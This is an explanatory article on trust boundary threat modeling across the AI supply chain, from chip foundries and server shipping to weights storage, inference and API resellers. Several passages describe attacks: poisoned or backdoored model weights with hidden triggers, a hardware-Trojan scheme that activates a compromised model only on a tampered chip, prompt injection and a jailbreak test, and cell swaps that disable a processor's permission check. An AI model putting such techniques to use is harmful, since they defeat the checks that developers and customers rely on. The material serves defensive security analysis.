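# Layered trust boundary models for the AI supply chain, from chips to inference access

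## What a trust boundary is, and the stages of the AI supply chain

A layered trust boundary model is a method for analyzing the security of something that passes between many parties. It divides the route into stages, marks each point where goods, data or control pass between parties that do not trust each other equally, and states what each party must believe there without checking. For artificial intelligence, the route starts with chip design, passes through chip factories, server makers, data centers, the companies that train models, and often a reseller, and ends with a customer reading an answer. Things go wrong at every stage. For example, a chip can reach a buyer barred by export law, a thief can copy a model, and a reseller can serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for.

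Layered trust boundary models are a family of methods with no single standard, and people divide the supply chain into layers to suit their own purposes. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) begins with training data and leaves out general hardware security. NVIDIA (2026), the leading designer of AI chips, puts energy at the bottom of its stack, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of market concentration, goes down as far as mined minerals. No published model appears to follow trust boundaries from the chip factory to the customer, so the nine-stage sequence used here combines partial models.

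### The basic terms

The term "trust boundary" comes from software security. It means a point where data, goods or control pass between parties or components that do not deserve equal trust. A web shop has one between the visitor's browser and its own server. The visitor controls the machine that runs the order form and can change even a price that the form displays as fixed, so a careful programmer has the server look up the price again.

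The term "trust boundary" is used loosely. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a blog post from a firm that trains engineers in threat modeling, traces the term through textbooks. The first edition of *Writing Secure Code* (2002) lacks it, the second (2003) defines it, and the preferred term in a 2004 book is "privilege boundaries". The firm has since dropped the word "trust" from its own teaching because some learners got stuck on it. In Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, "boundary" covers a conceptual location, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. It helps to distinguish these three because the enforcing system is sometimes missing. Zhou and colleagues describe such a case inside the language model itself. The application developer's instructions, the user's words and text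 from a web page should carry different authority, but the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in current models enforces the difference.

A principal is a party that can act in a system. The security specialist Crispin Cowan, quoted by Shostack + Friends, defines a principal by its "domain of access", the set of things it can reach. By that definition, one person with an ordinary account and an administrator account on the same laptop counts as two principals. In the AI supply chain, most principals are companies.

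An asset is whatever someone wants to protect. Cisco's *What Is Threat Modeling?* lists account data, intellectual property and "simply the reliable functioning of a system". An online bank's assets include its customer database and the reliable operation of its website.

A trust assumption is something a party relies on at a boundary without checking it. Anyone who installs a phone update assumes that nobody had broken into the manufacturer's build machines when the update was produced. Few phone owners could check this.

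A threat model describes who might attack, what access they have, why they would attack, and what defenses they would face. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defense. A threat model has to name the attacker because a defense can stop one attacker but not another. Disk encryption, for example, protects a laptop's data from a thief who takes the machine while it is off, but not from malicious software that runs while the owner is logged in.

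A system's *trusted computing base (TCB)* is the set of all components whose failure could break its security. NIST's definition includes any hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and other software that helps enforce the security policy. For example, a phone's lock screen depends on the processor, the firmware and the core of the operating system, so a flaw in any of them may open the phone, while a flaw in the calculator app should not. "Trusted" here means only that the system depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to take its definitions as "official" or "preferred" for any field.

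### From the chip factory to the customer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as the network of actors and components that contribute to developing and deploying AI. One company is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work.

Chip design and manufacture is the first of the nine stages. The designer sends a design to a factory, which returns silicon. NVIDIA contracts out every phase of manufacturing, so many companies handle some part of a chip before it is finished. TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products.

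Server makers build the chips into servers and sell them, sometimes through distributors. They hand over the machines with paperwork that names the buyer.

The data center operator then holds the servers and supplies power, cooling and a network. From this stage on, the chips mostly stay in place and the operator sells the use of them. Most AI development runs on rented chips in the cloud, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary.

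Next, a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic brings data and software to the machines to train a model. Some of this material comes from other suppliers. Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor among the firms that provide data, and developers also reuse outside software libraries and checkpoints, which are saved states of a model. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

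During storage, the developer keeps the weights as files and decides who may read them. It copies the weights to the machines that will run the model for customers. Some developers publish their weights, after which anyone can hold a copy.

Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. The machines now hold both the developer's weights and the customers' requests. Zhou and colleagues point out that the serving software processes requests from different customers together to save money, which creates a boundary between one customer and another. If an outside company owns the machines, the developer must rely on that company to leave the weights alone. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which hardware and software are running, can replace part of that reliance with evidence.

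Customers reach the model through an API, the interface that takes in their requests. The API checks the caller's key (a secret string tied to an account), applies limits, counts tokens for the bill and returns the answer. An intermediary may stand between the API and the customer, typically a reseller, a gateway or an aggregator that offers many models at one address. It holds an account with the provider and relays traffic between the provider and the customer. The customer receives text, along with a claim about which model wrote it and how many tokens that took.

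Cen and colleagues conclude that the supply chain is better understood as a network than as a straight line, since firms hold several roles and user data often flows back upstream to improve models. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs AI hardware, runs a cloud and trains models, so several of the handovers above take place inside one company. Boundaries still exist between teams with different access, but outsiders are less likely to see what crosses them.

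### Diversion and tampering

Any handover can fail in two ways, through diversion or tampering. Diversion occurs when an unauthorized party obtains a chip, a copy of the weights or the use of a model. It can leave the original intact and its owner unaware. Tampering is an unauthorized change to hardware, software, data, weights or answers, which alters what the next party receives.

Tampering is one of the six categories in STRIDE, a common checklist of threats in software engineering. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines it as "unauthorized data modification". Diversion fits the checklist less well. Theft of model weights falls under "information disclosure", but none of the six categories describes an intact server delivered to the wrong address. A trust boundary model that covers physical goods as well as data therefore needs diversion as an additional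 term.

Each party to a handover also trusts the other. The supplier trusts that the recipient is entitled to the item, which diversion exploits, while the recipient trusts that the item is unaltered, which tampering violates.

| Handover | The giver assumes that | The receiver assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, from factory to server maker | the chips go only into declared servers | the circuits match the design |
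| Servers, from server maker to data center | the buyer on the papers is the real user | nobody altered the hardware or firmware on the way |
| Rented machines, from data center to developer | the tenant is who it claims to be | the operator does not read or change the work |
| Weights, from training to storage | only authorized staff can copy the files | the training data and outside software did no hidden harm |
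| Weights, from storage to inference | the operator of the machines keeps no copy | the file is the one the developer approved |
| Access, from API to intermediary | the intermediary serves only permitted customers | the provider runs the model it names |
| Answers, from intermediary to customer | the customer does not share its account | the intermediary changed nothing in transit |

A case in Manhattan federal court illustrates chip diversion. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. According to the allegations reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads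 guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one defendant, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, he helped stage "dummy" servers for a US inspector after the real ones had left. The allegations do not suggest that anyone altered the real servers.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a research attack, not an incident, in which an untrusted manufacturer adds a hidden circuit to a custom AI chip and makes small matching changes to the model's weights. A buyer who tested only the model would miss the tampering, because the altered model seems clean by itself and the harmful behavior becomes possible only on the compromised chip.

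A thief diverts weights by copying them, so the developer still has its file and the service still runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Removing them changes only the thief's copy, so the developer's customers notice nothing. Tampering, by contrast, reaches people who believe they have the genuine model. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers deliberate changes to training data, weights or adapters (small add-ons that customize a model) that plant a bias or a hidden trigger. A company that downloads such a file may see normal answers until a request contains the trigger.

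Carelessness can give outsiders access to a model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of a web server that mistakenly exposes a configuration file containing an organization's API keys. A stranger who finds the keys can use the model at the organization's expense, and each request looks to the provider like one from a paying customer. The same work also describes tampering with access through gateway libraries, which are shared software that routes requests to many model providers. An attacker who compromises a popular library can place malicious code in the path of every request it routes.

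Someone who receives a tampered item has a reason to complain and can, in principle, compare it with a trusted reference. But a diverted item goes to someone who wanted it and will keep quiet, so whoever keeps the counts, shipping records and logs has to detect the diversion.

### Why chips, weights and access differ as assets

Chips are physical objects that can be counted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates computing hardware high on detectability, quantifiability and excludability, meaning how easily an owner can keep others from using it. It rates trained models low on the first two and medium on excludability. A chip also has finite capacity, so while one party uses it another cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on these properties. It argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips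 and verify that their uses are harmless, they can be confident that no dangerous development is going on in secret. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest that counting boxes is not enough, because inspectors would also need to check that the boxes contain working chips. Whoever holds a diverted chip controls its power and network connection. AP quotes NVIDIA as saying that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which presumably makes them harder to run but does not switch them off.

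Weights are information, so a thief can make a perfect copy and leave the original in place. Theft is also close to irreversible, because deleting the original file does not remove the copies that others have made. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this as the "copy problem". Secrecy works until the first leak and poorly afterwards, which may be why a model is still rated "medium" for excludability. Running a stolen model also takes hardware. The same paper estimated in 2024 that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while serving a model in high demand takes thousands. Scarce chips might therefore stop a thief from offering a stolen model to the public while doing little to stop private use.

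Access is a continuing service. The customer never holds the model, every request passes through machines that the provider runs or rents, and the provider can cancel a key or close an account at any time. Misuse of access is therefore the easiest of these losses to stop, provided somebody notices and acts. However, *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that API keys may stay valid after the model they belonged to has been retired. Even after the provider cuts off access, the customer keeps every answer already received.

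## How a layered model is drawn up

A layered model consists of a diagram and a set of questions about every line on it that crosses a boundary. The method comes from software engineering, where it is called threat modeling. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) describe Microsoft's version in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*. They concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, so two competent teams may draw the same system differently and have no agreed test of which drawing is better.

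The method also applies to the AI supply chain, and one crossing can illustrate this. Suppose a developer copies the weights of a model it has trained from its own storage to machines rented from a cloud company, where the model will answer customers' requests.

### The steps

The analyst first lists the assets and the principals. In the example, the assets include the weights, the customers' requests and the rented computing time. The principals are the developer, the cloud company and the customers, and the analyst splits a company into separate principals where its staff have different access. Zhou and colleagues name six classes of asset for a hosted model. Two of these are easy to overlook because they are not files: the behavior the provider promises, such as refusing certain requests, and the computing time, quotas and billing behind the service.

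Next, the analyst draws the flows in a data flow diagram. A circle stands for a process, a pair of parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a data flow, and a rectangle for an "interactor", a person or system outside the scope of the drawing. A dotted line marks a trust boundary. Here the weights file is a data store, its transfer to the cloud is a data flow, the program that serves the model is a process, and the cloud company's administrators are interactors.

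Hernan and colleagues give rules of thumb for catching mistakes in a diagram and apply them to a sales-reporting system for an invented company. Their first diagram contains a database that nobody reads, because the customer never mentioned any readers. Readers can leak data, so the diagram needs them. Data also needs a process to move it, since it cannot pass from someone's head straight to a disk. Similar parts inside one boundary can be merged. With AI software, some merging is unavoidable. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts 11,508 packages behind a reference stack of 48 open-source projects.

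Hernan and colleagues also advise drawing a boundary from one side at a time. Their corrected diagram shows the salespeople's computers as rectangles with no inner detail, because an attacker on that side can ignore the company's software. A complete model has a second diagram in which the server is the outsider. The weights transfer therefore needs two diagrams, one for the developer and one for the cloud company. The two sides may not agree on where the boundaries are. Shostack + Friends points out that the clients of a shared service distrust one another, while the server's operator may or may not care about that distinction. Once their data has crossed to the server, the clients have to trust the operator to keep it separate, or encrypt it.

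The third step is to put a boundary wherever control changes hands. Such changes are obvious when a server is delivered but less so inside a company. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* offers a finer rule, which starts a new stage where the security concerns change materially because different people have access, different things are exposed, or the means of access differ. For example, supervised fine-tuning trains a model on sample instructions and responses, and alignment trains it on people's preferences between answers. Whoever prepares the samples can poison the fine-tuning, and whoever ranks the answers can corrupt the alignment, so the two count as separate stages, even though many frameworks merge them. The rule is a heuristic that leaves room for judgment. It also puts a boundary where the weights arrive on the rented machines, because the cloud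 company's administrators may then be able to access a file that only the developer's staff could access before.

The analyst then writes down the trust assumption. Hernan and colleagues remark that people trust a mechanic with their car and a dentist with their teeth, but not the other way round, so the assumption should say what one party trusts the other to do. "The developer trusts the cloud company" is too vague to be useful. A better assumption is "No administrator at the cloud company copies the weights out of memory", because it is specific enough that it could be false and people can ask how it would be verified.

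Some assumptions underlie all the later ones, such as the assumption that the chips are secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a data center that rival governments would both have to trust. They would need confidence that none of the many companies behind its chips, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. It is unclear what could provide that confidence, and establishing it might take years of collaboration. However, the paper allows that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips are insecure. Someone modeling a commercial service would probably just mark the assumption as unchecked, which at least keeps readers from taking it as verified.

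The fifth step is to name the adversary who could cross. Zhou and colleagues use six classes:

- a user who can only send queries;
- a user who can upload data to customize the model;
- someone who plants text in web pages or files that the model will read;
- an observer who watches response times or encrypted traffic;
- the provider itself, or an intermediary;
- an attacker among the upstream suppliers of data, models or software.

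The classes are not ordered by strength. The observer can learn about other customers without seeing any content, while the provider sees every prompt but not what the customer keeps on its own computer. One person can belong to several classes. For the weights transfer, the main candidates are an insider at the cloud company and an outsider who has broken into it.

Finally, the analyst records what enforces the boundary and what evidence it leaves. According to teaching material from Tufts University, calls across a boundary often need authentication (proof of who is calling) and authorization (a check that the caller has permission), and the receiving side may have to validate or block the data. Those checks can stop an attack, and evidence allows someone to reconstruct events afterwards. A boundary can have either without the other. In arc42's *Threat Modeling*, the lasting product of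 the exercise is a trace that links each ranked threat to a decision, the decision's owner and the evidence for it, and this trace matters more than the workshop diagram.

### Applying STRIDE to a crossing

STRIDE gives the analyst a list of things that could go wrong. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The Threats To Our Products*, an internal Microsoft memo from 1999, recommended that all of the company's product teams use it during design. Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have. For instance, spoofing violates authentication, and elevation of privilege violates authorization.

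Repudiation, the least familiar of the six, means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Microsoft's *threat modeling tool threats* illustrates the remedy with a buyer who signs for a parcel and a seller who keeps the signature as proof of receipt. The same remedy applies to a shipment of servers, although a signature proves only that someone signed and doesn't show where the servers went next.

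Different parts of the diagram are open to different threats. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six STRIDE threats. Guidelines from UC Davis mention a second variant, STRIDE-per-Interaction, in which the analyst examines exchanges between parts. It suits a supply chain because a handover is an exchange. The table below applies this variant to the weights transfer and adds a row for diversion, which STRIDE does not fully cover.

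| Threat | What could happen | What could enforce the boundary | What evidence could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another machine poses as the rented server and receives the weights | The server proves its identity with a secret key before the transfer starts | A log of the identity check |
| Tampering | Someone alters the file on the way or after it arrives | The developer signs the file, and the server refuses to load a file whose signature fails | The result of each signature check |
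| Repudiation | An employee denies having started an extra copy | Every employee uses a personal account, and nobody can edit the logs | A log entry with a name and time |
| Information disclosure | An intruder or administrator reads the weights from disk or memory | Encryption on disk and in transit, and hardware-protected memory while the model runs | Access logs and an attestation of the machine's state |
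| Denial of service | Someone deletes the copy or blocks the transfer, and the model goes offline | Spare copies and a second supplier | Alerts and customer complaints |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's request exploits a flaw in the serving program and takes over the machine | The serving program runs with few permissions, apart from other programs | Records of unexpected commands |
| Diversion | The cloud company keeps a usable copy after the contract ends | Encryption keys that the developer can withdraw, and a contract | Possibly none |

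The tampering row is the easiest to fill because a signature check takes little effort and has a clear result. Information disclosure is harder because the company under suspicion may own the logs that might reveal it. In the diversion row, the recipient was entitled to the file when it arrived, so every check during the transfer would pass. The developer would need evidence about what happened months later.

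A full table for every crossing would be long, so analysts rank the threats. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, and a score of 5 or less is low. Attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, get a likelihood of 1. Weight poisoning therefore scores at most 5 and always ranks as low, however bad the result would be. This may suit a small company deciding what to fix first, but it would mislead a developer whose likely adversary is a state, because a state has the resources for such attacks.

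Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also translate each letter of STRIDE for AI. Spoofing means impersonating a model, as when a website offers free access to a well-known model and records the code that users paste in. Elevation of privilege means getting around the model's safety training. They tested the approach on one chatbot in a sandbox, running 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% after the researchers cleaned up the retrieved documents and tightened the chatbot's instructions. The test covered defenses at the customer's end of the chain, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch anything further upstream.

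In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modeling methods for AI, one of them based on STRIDE, to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The company depends on an outside supplier for a central part of the system, the language models hosted by Microsoft, yet none of the methods identified a supply-chain threat. The STRIDE-based method also missed prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions, though the other two caught it. The researchers note that none of the methods had diagram symbols or threat lists for supply-chain items such as third-party libraries. They tested only one system, but this explanation applies widely because a checklist can find problems only in what the analyst has drawn.

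Going through the crossings one by one can also miss weaknesses that arise when parts are combined. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that parts which resist spoofing separately may not resist it once joined into a larger system. Joining them often breaks an assumption behind one of the parts, for example that a program would never be connected to the internet.

### Published models compared

The model an analyst draws up depends heavily on which published model they start from. Besides the models already mentioned, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), which consists largely of tables of threats, mitigations and impacts. The table below compares five models.

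| Model | How it divides the chain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Five layers (model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly, output) and five trust boundaries | Chip making, shipping, and any cloud or hardware security unrelated to serving models |
| Cesarano and Monperrus | Four layers (data acquisition, training, integration and inference, shared infrastructure) and three abstractions (artifacts, transformations, infrastructure) | Everything that is not software, including chips and shipping |
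| *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* | Four layers with 32 stages: data (6), model (9), distribution (5), application (12) | Chip making and shipping; "distribution" refers to model files |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Four parts (data, model, application, infrastructure), each covered once for making a model and once for using it | Chip making and sale; it touches on hardware tampering only briefly |
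| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Five layers (user interface, application, model, infrastructure, data sources) | Chip making and shipping; "infrastructure" refers to data storage and processing |

All five leave out the chip factory and the sale of chips, apparently because their intended readers build or buy AI software and receive their hardware as a finished product or a rented service. Cesarano and Monperrus, who study four gaps in software integrity, exclude chips by defining the supply chain as a collection of software components, and even their "infrastructure" is software. The lifecycle paper compares its model with 12 other frameworks and rates each on "end-to-end coverage", which it uses to mean coverage from the sourcing of data to the retirement of the AI model.

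Of the five models, the Coalition for Secure AI's comes closest to covering hardware. It recommends that organizations running their own machines use digital signatures and secure boot, in which a machine checks its software as it starts, partly to protect against tampering during transit or installation. This advice is for the recipient of a server and would not help a manufacturer whose servers went to the wrong country. None of the five models would be of much use to an export inspector.

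The models have different strengths in the stages they cover. Zhou and colleagues attach adversaries to numbered boundaries, which makes their model the easiest to use for questions about who could attack whom. The lifecycle model has the finest divisions and includes retirement, which most of the frameworks reviewed alongside it omit. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most practical advice on evidence. It warns that contracts can limit what a customer sees of a managed service, and suggests asking the provider for attestations, access logs and independent audits. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* sorts threats by what the attacker wants, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It works better as a catalog to consult at each boundary than as a map of the chain.

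### Using a model to find gaps

A finished model can also reveal gaps in oversight. The lifecycle model, for example, assigns provisions from the EU AI Act, a NIST framework and an international standard to the stages they regulate. Of the 11 provisions on the data and model layers, 10 shape decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 provisions from the model's release onwards require evidence, such as documentation and logs. A company could therefore meet every later requirement without any outsider having verified its training choices. Other analysts might place some provisions differently, but a few changes would not remove the pattern.

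Zhou and colleagues did the same for research. They searched four databases for work on the security of hosted language models, found 2,316 records and kept 91 studies after screening. They added 29 more by following citations and running extra searches on neglected topics. Of the 120 studies, 52 cover attacks, 50 cover defenses and 18 are measurement or benchmark studies. The researchers labeled each study by layer, adversary and the security goal at stake.

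Fifty-three studies (44.2%) address behavioral integrity, which means that a model follows its provider's policy and gives instructions the right priority. These include work on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The confidentiality of users and their data appears in 46 studies, and that of models and applications in 25. The other three goals are service integrity (whether customers get the model and the bill they agreed to), availability and cost, and accountability. Together these three appear in only 16 studies (13.3%). A study can count toward several goals, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

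The provider or an intermediary is labeled as the adversary in 20 of the 50 defense studies, but in only 6 of the 70 studies of attacks and measurements. Of those 6, 2 examine providers that misreport what they serve. Researchers have thus designed many defenses against dishonest providers but collected little evidence of how they would behave. Supply-chain attackers appear in 5 studies, none of which proposes a defense.

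Zhou and colleagues also asked who could deploy each defense. Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 on their own, and the other 30 require the provider to act. Most of those 20 guard an application against hostile users or hostile text, and only six protect the customer from the provider. Five of the six disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt, and the other is a statistical test of whether the service runs the expected model. The ten cryptographic and hardware defenses offer the strongest protection against the provider, but all of them require the provider's cooperation.

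Studies have also tested defenses less realistically than attacks. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 included a live commercial service, compared with 15 of the 50 defense studies. Only 7 of the 120 studies cover more than one layer, so there is little evidence on how well protections at different layers work together.

The sample has several limits. Zhou and colleagues tried to cover the other goals comprehensively but included only representative studies of behavioral integrity, because that literature is so large. The true share of behavioral integrity is therefore probably above 44.2%. Recent work is underrepresented, with 28 studies from 2025 against 55 from 2024, so newer topics may have received more attention than the counts suggest. One researcher labeled all the studies and a second checked a random 30. They agreed least on whether a defense had been tested against attackers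 who adapt to it and on who could deploy it, so the figure of 20 out of 50 is less reliable than the others.

The researchers also excluded 74 papers for not studying models as services. This may have removed some work on poisoned model files, which would make supply-chain attacks look more neglected than they are. The percentages are based on the number of papers, and a topic may have few papers because it is unimportant or because it is hard to study from outside a company. The second explanation seems more likely for service integrity, since an outsider cannot see what a provider actually runs.

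### The zero-trust objection

Some security specialists would object to starting with boundaries, because they consider perimeters obsolete. Jon Measham, a former employee of Britain's Royal Mail, coined the word "de-perimeterisation" in 2001, and a group of security specialists called the Jericho Forum took it up. A perimeter does little to separate inside from outside when staff work from home, companies keep their data in other companies' clouds, and intruders log in with stolen passwords. This argument led to zero trust, an approach in which a request's place on the network is not a reason to trust it. The system checks who is making each request and whether they have permission.

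The objection does apply to some published models. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) models a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries, one of them around model management. It treats flows across the boundaries as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside them are secure, because the components there trust each other. An intruder with a stolen model management password could presumably copy a model from one machine to another inside that boundary, and the analysis would not flag it.

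Hernan and colleagues had already met the problem in their sales-reporting example, where one flow lies entirely inside a boundary. They write that a strict theorist would ignore that flow, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They still consider it, but at a lower priority, partly because the diagram may be wrong. If the database at the end of the flow turned out to be on another machine, the flow would need almost as much attention as one from outside the boundary.

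The reply to the objection is that zero trust multiplies boundaries. If every service checks every request, every service has its own boundary, and someone still has to write down the principals, the assumption and the adversary for each. web443's *Trust Boundaries* notes that zero trust still requires clear definitions of trust levels and the transitions between them, and that a modern system may have dozens of boundaries among its small services. The site is anonymous and offers no data, but the reply follows from what zero trust requires. The objection is therefore sound against analysts who draw one boundary and trust everything inside it, but much weaker against drawing boundaries in general.

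Checking every crossing has drawbacks. The lifecycle model's most fundamental limitation is its complexity, with 53 units to examine when its supporting categories are included. Its suggested starting point for organizations is the four layers and the three points where responsibility passes between them. Zero trust also concentrates trust in the system that issues identities and approves or denies requests, which becomes part of the trusted computing base of everything behind it.

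Zero trust is less useful in the physical part of the chain. Software can check every request, but a crated server cannot authenticate itself until someone unpacks it and switches it on. Between the factory and the data center, the boundaries are loading docks, customs posts and locked rooms. Weeks may pass between checks, and during that time the owner relies on traditional perimeter security.

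## Chip design, manufacture and firmware

Shipping a server in a locked truck protects it only from changes made after packing. By then, the server's AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, have passed through several companies, none of which could check everything it received.

### From design files to a finished server

Engineers at a chip design company describe a circuit's logic in code, and design software turns the code into a physical layout. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, explains that the company also licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside vendors. The company sends the layout files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry produces photomasks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build up the circuit on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. A packaging plant cuts the wafers into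 single chips, called dies, and mounts the good ones beside stacks of memory. Assemblers then put the packaged processors on circuit boards and build the boards into servers.

A chip's manufacturing route can be long even when the chip has a domestic label. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* traces the route of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in mid-2026. TSMC makes some of the dies in Arizona and sends them roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where it packages each pair with eight memory stacks made in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. Foxconn and Wistron plan to use the finished processors to assemble systems in Texas. The research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced chip fabrication at about 90%, so few designers could have a second foundry make the same chip for comparison.

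| Handover | What the next party can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit block, from vendor to chip designer | The block does its stated job in simulation | The block does nothing else when a rare input arrives |
| Layout files, from designer to foundry | The layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules | The circuit does what the designer intended |
| Dies and memory, from their makers to the packaging plant | Each part passes its electrical tests | The silicon matches the approved layout |
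| Packaged processors, from packaging plant to server assembler | The processor runs at its rated speed | The sealed package contains only the intended parts |
| Servers, from assembler to data center | The machine starts and reports the expected parts and firmware versions | The reports are true |

The tests at these handovers look for accidental defects. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests and later return wrong results, which they call silent data corruption. The tests offer even less protection against tampering, because a saboteur would design a fault to pass them.

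### Hidden circuits, substituted parts and altered firmware

A hardware Trojan is a hidden circuit that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture, and it usually stays inactive until triggered. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes one that University of Florida researchers built for a demonstration. They hid it in a small component of an encryption circuit, where a specific three-byte sequence made it leak the secret key, bit by bit, through a status light. The chance of that sequence occurring by accident was about six in 100 million per clock cycle, so routine testing would probably never trigger it.

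Other Trojans do damage without stealing anything. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or block vendor that alters an accelerator's arithmetic units so that they wear out early. The chip passes the designer's final test because the fault has not developed yet, and the errors appear later, during inference. An operator might well blame ordinary wear, because hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

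A saboteur can also swap or add a component on the circuit board without altering the chips. This leaves physical evidence, but a server's main board carries hundreds of tiny parts, and an inspector would need to know which ones belong there.

Firmware is easier to alter than a chip's design or manufacture, because an attacker can change it at the factory, in transit or over a network years later. It runs beneath the operating system, where most security software cannot inspect it, and it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face.

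### Detecting hidden circuits

Detection is easiest before manufacture, while the design is still a file. The Florida team's AI assistant, VeriChat, counted the memory elements in the doctored component and flagged several that the component did not need. It then simulated the leak and produced a formal proof that the design could release data it should protect. However, the team had planted the Trojan itself, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well VeriChat would find unknown ones. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys similar tools and tries the approach on an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design. None of these checks would reveal a change that the foundry made after receiving the files.

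To find changes made to a chip during manufacture, someone has to compare the finished chip with its layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* for four chips made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometers (nm), where smaller numbers mean newer and denser technology. They ground the chips down, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and used software to compare more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small logic blocks that make up a digital circuit, with the layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that they found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they had changed the layouts instead. This is a fair test of the comparison, but a careful attacker would not choose most of the changes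 they made.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the Bochum team's images and found a problem that sharper images may not solve. The Bochum team had hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would close the gap. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells with different functions looked identical. Many of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it.

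Dorschel and colleagues then showed how an attacker could exploit such lookalike pairs. They swapped two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small processor and three in the 65 nm layout, which made the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a restricted operation always allow it. They confirmed this in simulation and did not manufacture the chips. They also did not try electrical tests, and more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the cells. The easiest defense is for the designer to identify the lookalike pairs in advance and avoid using them, which has little effect on chip area or speed.

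It is unclear how well any of this applies to AI accelerators. TSMC makes Blackwell on a 4 nm-class process, far denser than anything in these tests. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that smaller processes have more lookalike cells, but their 90, 65 and 40 nm libraries scored about the same on average and only the 28 nm one stood out. A current accelerator is probably harder to inspect, but four libraries are too few to estimate how much harder.

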